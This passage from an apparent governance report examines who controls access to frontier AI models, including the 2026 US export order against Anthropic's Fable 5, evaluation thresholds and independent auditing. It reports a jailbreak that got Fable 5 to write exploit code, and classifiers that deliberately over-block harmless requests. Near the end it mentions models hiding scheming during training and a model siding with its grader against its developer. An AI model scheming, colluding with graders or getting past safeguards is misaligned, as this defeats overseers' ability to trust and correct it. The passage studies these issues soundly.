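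By this standard, downstream institutions have little control over developers. Outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but at most laboratories they cannot stop anything. Publication would not change that for a hospital, but the hospital would know whom to call, and a buying group could write the same questions into its next contract, with a penalty for a false answer. Fear of embarrassment might also influence developers, as it did with Fable 5's hidden limits, although a company can name a senior person and carry on as before.

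The same questions apply to the hospital, which has less excuse for not answering them because it controls its own use of the triage tool. It should be able to say who can switch the tool off on a Sunday night and when someone last tested this.

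## Who decides who may use a frontier model, and what happens when access is withdrawn?

A hospital can choose who switches off its triage tool, but the model's developer or a cloud provider that hosts the model can still switch off the model it relies on. A government can also cause a model to be withdrawn. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

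### How a provider decides whether to answer

Every request to a model behind an API carries a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer's account. The provider's servers check that the account is open, has permission to use the model, and is within its rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens (words or fragments of words) it may send in a given period. Safety filters then examine the request and often the answer. If a check fails, the customer's software gets an error message or, for some filters, an answer from a weaker model. A customer that rents the model through a cloud provider must also keep its cloud account in good standing.

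Developers decide who can open an account. They publish lists of supported countries, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list includes mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. These rules depend on what the provider knows about its users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people register with little more than an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. A user can disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, and an approved user can pass answers on to anyone.

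Terms of service can exclude competitors too. According to the blog of the software vendor SoftwareSeni, Anthropic has cut off access to Claude since 2025 for companies including OpenAI, xAI and the coding start-up Windsurf. Windsurf did not compete with Anthropic in frontier models, but OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but this does not apply when it ends a single customer's access.

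### Why developers keep models behind an API

A developer that keeps the weights to itself can look for misuse, close a suspected attacker's account and repair a safeguard for all users at once. Anthropic made such a repair to Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier now blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

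Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, so as a safety margin it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. The model therefore refuses some ordinary work from honest users, but a minor jailbreak unlocks only answers that are of little use for an attack. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June.

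All of this is possible because every request passes through machines that Anthropic controls or rents, which also means that anyone with power over Anthropic can stop the requests. The safety benefit may be short-lived. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models with similar hacking skills within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If Anthropic is right, keeping a model behind an API mainly gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get equally good tools.

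### Who got Mythos first?

Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

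The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model.

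This is a sensible way to pick the first 200 users of a dangerous tool, because one repair by a widely used supplier protects all of its customers, including hospitals that never use the model themselves. But the criterion favours very large organisations, and some of the first users, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom, also supply or finance Anthropic's computing. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need tools this strong. Its announcement of the expansion mentions no way for organisations that are left out to appeal.

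The US government had some influence over the list as well. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But Anthropic told reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About a month later the company announced the larger expansion, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the government. It is unclear what changed officials' minds.

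News reports often use "Mythos" for several models, which makes the dates confusing. Mythos Preview went to Glasswing partners in April. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both came out on 9 June and share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The government's order on 12 June named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which would include Mythos Preview.

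### Did Google cut Meta off from Gemini?

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Google had limited Meta's access to its Gemini models. Google told Meta around March that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and the restrictions were still in place in June. They delayed some of Meta's internal projects, and Meta asked its staff to use fewer tokens. Some accounts say that Google cut off Meta's access in March, but SoftwareSeni, which writes of "cutting off" a major user, concedes that the reduction was partial. Neither company has published the size of the reduction, and both declined to comment.

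There is good evidence that Google really was short of computing power. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that it was, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have been higher, according to Nusca (2026), in *Google*. Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips, as The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports. A company with spare capacity would have little reason to pay that much, nearly $8,400 per chip per month. Several other Google clients also faced limits, but Meta felt them most because its demand was exceptionally high, according to Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models*.

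SoftwareSeni argues that competition mattered too, because Google had to decide whom to serve first and Meta competes with it in advertising and AI models. This is plausible, but the blog offers no evidence of Google's motives. Testing it would require comparing the percentage cut to Meta's allocation with the cuts to equally large customers that don't compete with Google, and only Google has those figures. A customer whose allocation is cut usually can't tell whether the provider was short of capacity or was putting a competitor at a disadvantage.

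Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams because Gemini worked better than Meta's Llama models, but it has been moving that work to its own newer model, Muse Spark. Few other customers could respond to a shortage by training a replacement. A hospital could ask for guaranteed capacity in its contract, but in a shortage it would be bidding against companies like Meta.

### The June 2026 export order

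The June shutdown was unrelated to capacity. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers before releasing the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and their report reached the government.

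At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company would now need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but gave no details of what had prompted the order.

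Under the order, US citizens and permanent residents could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everybody that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding, and said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

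| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts approved organisations for Mythos 5 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, once reconnected |
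| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations first, with others to follow |

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

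Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. Officials could reply that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's, because Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level abilities. That is a good reason to demand a quick repair, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model from everyone in the meantime.

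There may also have been a second concern. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Other observers suspected a grudge, since Anthropic was already fighting the defence department in court over its blacklisting of the company. Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

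Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. For four days, only customers on the government's list could use Mythos 5. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of vetted partners at the government's request.

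Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and significant computing power for tests.

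The order probably affected other developers too. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary way for companies to show new models to the government before release. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next developer volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A company that has seen Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days will find it hard to treat a government request to see its models as optional.

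### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. If the department finds an unacceptable risk of this, it can privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence. The department had often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

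Both provisions concern exports. If Anthropic sent a copy of its weights to Paris, that would fairly easily count as an export, but a customer in Paris who uses the API receives only the model's answers. The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether answering someone's question releases the model to them.

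The Commerce Department has not published its reasoning, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct it. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If a jailbreak might give foreign actors hacking tools, the cautious choice is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

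The government could also argue that enough remote use gives away part of the model through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer could contain "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, for example if the answer explained how to build a cyberattack tool.

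The opposing case relies mainly on the department's own past positions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The essay answers the distillation argument by comparing models to software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can, with effort, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a deemed export.

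The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, adds that the department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, a power Congress would hardly need to grant if the department already had it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for fears about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using those fears to restrict every foreigner in every country.

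The opponents have the better reading of the current rules. Rozenshtein's argument about answers is the government's most promising one, but while it could support blocking attack code sent to a foreign user, it would not support stopping a French hospital from summarising its letters. Lutnick's order restricted the models as a whole, without naming dangerous kinds of answer or the controlled items they would help to build. A narrower control on the weights would have a firmer basis, but it would not restrict ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. It could also shut out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

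Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a dozen questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

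### What customers and allies lost

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said every company building on American AI still faces the same threat, as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

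Lawsuits are a poor remedy for a short suspension. Eighteen days without access can harm a small company, but courts seldom rule that quickly, and the government can end a case by lifting the order. Suing Anthropic would have been harder still, since contracts for online services commonly excuse a supplier that stops to obey the law. In practice, customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which still worked. Our imagined hospital could have moved its triage tool to one of them after retesting the tool on the hospital's own messages.

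Foreign governments had even less recourse. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, although it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The European Commission said only that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The 26 June exemption went to US institutions, so allies waited longer than American companies for a tool they also wanted for defence.

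This episode is evidence that governments can control even powerful frontier developers. Within a few hours, one letter changed what hundreds of millions of people could use. The government needed no new law and no help from the institutions where people were using the models. Those institutions had no part in the decision or in the talks that ended the suspension. The resulting commitments are between Anthropic and the government, and hospitals got no promise of notice before the next suspension or of a say in when one would be justified.

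The government could cut off access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic provided the model through an API. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order three days later could not have recalled the copies. With API access, a government can keep the power to stop a model and still give its users some protection if the law specifies what evidence an official needs, how quickly someone independent must review the order, and which essential services may continue in the meantime. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

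### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

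These controls would thus not cover remote use, which the US order treated as an export. But a hospital that has to keep patient data in its own country would need to run the model on local servers, and that might require a licence if the model is a restricted Chinese one.

The draft also affects Chinese open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, so a hospital could keep the weights it has downloaded, but new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If the final rules keep that requirement for restricted models, a hospital that chose open weights to avoid depending on an American company might be unable to upgrade without Beijing's approval.

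## Who sets the tests, the danger thresholds and the security levels?

Lutnick's order restricted two models but not their competitors, and China's final rules will also have to separate restricted models from the rest. AI developers mostly make such distinctions themselves, using tests and danger thresholds they choose. In June 2026 an executive order also gave the US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, the power to judge models with a classified test. Hospitals, insurers and professional bodies have no formal role in either process.

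### From a test score to a decision

A test score has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. Testers choose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Someone sets a pass mark, and someone decides what must happen to a model that reaches it. In the study of triage tools for Medicaid patients, for example, no tool qualified to work without a physician, but some might have if the pass marks had been lower.

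In tests for dangerous abilities, a high score brings extra duties. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks and adds safeguards if it solves at least 50. If the model can solve a share p of all tasks of this kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

That is about five percentage points here. A model that can solve 54% of such tasks would score below 50 nearly one time in five, and the developer would then release it without the safeguards.

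A model's score can depend more on the testers' effort than on chance. It usually solves more tasks with better tools, more time and several attempts. Engineers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's full ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that only seven committed to full elicitation. A developer in a hurry has a reason to stop early, because a low score saves it work.

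### How OpenAI defines a dangerous model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model must receive extra safeguards. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must secure it during development and add safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs the safeguards during development too.

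For biological weapons, High means that the model gives a "novice" (anyone with basic relevant technical training) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Critical means that the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

Neither definition contains a number, so someone has to judge what counts as meaningful help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which the earlier version of the framework had listed as a danger. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements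 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

This discretion can also make the company more cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet that definition. A fixed numerical threshold might not have triggered that classification. But no customer or professional body could have required OpenAI to make that decision, and none can vote on changes to the definitions.

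Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, but the same label can mean different things. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives someone with a science education real help with a known weapon, and Critical if it makes such a weapon significantly easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's High threshold refers to a "novice", whose skill falls somewhere between those two people's, so a buyer can't assume that two models rated High are equally dangerous.

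### How well must a company guard its weights?

Safeguards on a model's answers are of little use if someone steals the weights. The usual scale for rating how well weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company's defences could probably stop.

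| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

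Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Developers describe their security in terms close to this scale. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommends SL2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons and hacking, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its protections should stop organised criminals, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company from that claim. This is roughly SL3, except for the exclusion of insiders. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a hospital that buys API access cannot check them.

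In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examine how such standards could be enforced. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. The regimes that worked had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and penalties for failure. They used these findings to build three governance models for AI, which they compared with self-regulation.

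| Approach | Who must comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

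Under the first model, inspectors would visit developers, government hackers would test their defences, and a regulator could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues consider this the best protection against hostile states, but it needs an act of Congress and would cost industry the most. The second model relies on purchasing power, which the defence department also used in its dispute with Anthropic. A certificate would also help smaller buyers such as hospitals, which could require one in their contracts without having to inspect a data centre. But if certification is voluntary, the certifying body has to keep its standards low enough for companies to join.

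### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
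2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order's 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The public might wait much longer. The rejected May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

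The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be a covered model under section 3. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the test is classified to keep adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

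The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export law, a power the order had left in place.

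Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These institutions could receive a covered model to defend their systems, but they have no say in which models the NSA designates or who else gets early access.

### The framework that the White House kept private

An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went over it with industry the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and that companies outside the meetings still lacked information about it.

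The public account comes from people who attended or were briefed. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. If this is accurate, the framework covers the use of unreleased models inside the company, which many governance proposals neglect. The Hugging Face break-in involved such a model.

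The definition leaves out open-weight models, including those from China. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) explains that smaller and open-source developers still have reason to worry, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

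Reports differ on how involved the largest developers were in writing the threshold. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were jointly designing it, citing a Tech Times investigation of 28 July. Enterprise DNA sells AI services, and its article wrongly describes the government's review as mandatory. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says that those three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting on 4 August.

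The order suggests a more limited role for companies. It directs agencies to set the classified threshold, and to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Companies could therefore have helped write the procedure without choosing the threshold. They could also have influenced the threshold informally, since several of them already had testing agreements with the government. The claim that five companies co-designed the threshold is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Publishing the names of everyone who commented on the drafts would largely settle the question without revealing any test questions.

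The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had submitted its new Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. The White House had not released the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

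Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that the government may need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following the example of export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key length that brought a product under control but kept its assessment methods secret. It could likewise keep the test questions classified while publishing the hacking abilities that trigger a review, or while using a simple public screen such as the amount of computing used in training. A small developer would then know whether the rules applied to it.

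### Is this licensing in practice?

A licensing system normally requires a company to ask permission before it acts, lets an official refuse, and punishes a company that goes ahead anyway. The order does none of these. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out, and the 30-day review window is a maximum. The order also excludes open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with licensing because nobody can reverse their release.

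The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* supports the term in its title with the later case of GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI had limited at the government's request. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad release. The Center argues that the export order had made such requests hard to refuse.

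The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration, but critics on the right use similar language. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A law firm also warned developers, in an analysis on Mondaq, that refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

The word "licensing" fits the release of GPT-5.6 better than it fits the order. OpenAI asked, and officials delayed the public launch before allowing it. But a licensing system would also have a known penalty for going ahead without approval, and nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had done so. If a developer skipped the review of a covered model and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the system really is voluntary.

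The lack of rules may matter more to outsiders than the name. An ordinary licence applicant can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal. The Center gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. It reports no such case, but one would be hard to detect when the criteria for trusted partners are unpublished. The order also gives a company refused early access nothing to cite in an appeal.

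### Who controls the public benchmarks?

Public benchmarks have no official force, but customers, investors and journalists use them to compare models. A developer wants a high score on them, and can improve its chances by testing more often than its rivals or seeing the questions in advance.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test many versions and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. This data helps developers train models that Arena's users prefer.

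A developer can raise its published score by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, but random voting error affects their scores. The best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10. Singh, Nan and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

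The Arena's operators replied that the study contained errors, that any developer could test models before release, and that a developer's decision to run more tests was not unfair to others. They also said that published scores reflect the model the public can use. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the lucky 20 points, but not the advantage of trying 27 versions and learning which style voters like. Some of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the evidence from the identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

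The Arena's operators had already tightened their rules in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, not the version it released. They later turned the project into a company, raised $100 million and began selling evaluations to developers. The Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks, which gives it a new reason to keep them satisfied.

Epoch AI, whose estimates of chip ownership appear above, released a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. It did not say then that OpenAI had paid for the set. The funding became public that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

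Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI then set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and began publishing its own test results. In April 2025 it found that the released version of o3 scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, so this result doesn't show that it cheated. But the model customers bought was less capable than the headline result suggested.

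### Who could test models independently?

An independent evaluator needs more from a developer than permission to ask questions. How much more depends on what it wants to find out.

| Kind of evaluation | Access it needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| A profession's own test | API access to a dated version, notice of changes, and a promise not to keep or train on the questions |
| A double-blind test | The weights, loaded into a sealed computer, and approval of the code that runs there |
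| A company audit | Internal documents, staff, security records and unreleased models |
| An assessment of a training run | Intermediate versions, training data and records of how staff handled warning signs |

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote audits of AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts API credits from several of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Illinois law will require auditing on a larger scale from 2028. To fund auditing on that scale, Brundage has suggested either pooled industry funding or a rule that the audited company pays but cannot choose its auditor. Such a rule would remove an auditor's main reason to be lenient, the fear of losing the client.

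*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private certifiers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is a strong incentive to take part, but people injured by such misuse could not sue the developer. If developers could choose their certifier, certifiers might compete for business by being lenient.

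Even a respected evaluator can examine only what the developer agrees to show. After the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine training too, because it expects some models to show signs of scheming midway through and hide them by the end. In one of its experiments, an OpenAI model sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time in an earlier version and 87% in a late one, a change that testing only one version would have missed.

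Another obstacle is that each side has secrets. Evaluators who send questions through an ordinary API reveal them to the developer, which could then train on them. Developers, for their part, rarely hand over weights. In 2026 AVERI and Google tried a double-blind test, in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the weights. The test worked as follows:

1. Google and AVERI approved the code that would run inside a sealed part of a computer called an enclave.
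2. The hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running that code.
3. Encrypted weights and encrypted questions entered the enclave, where the model answered.
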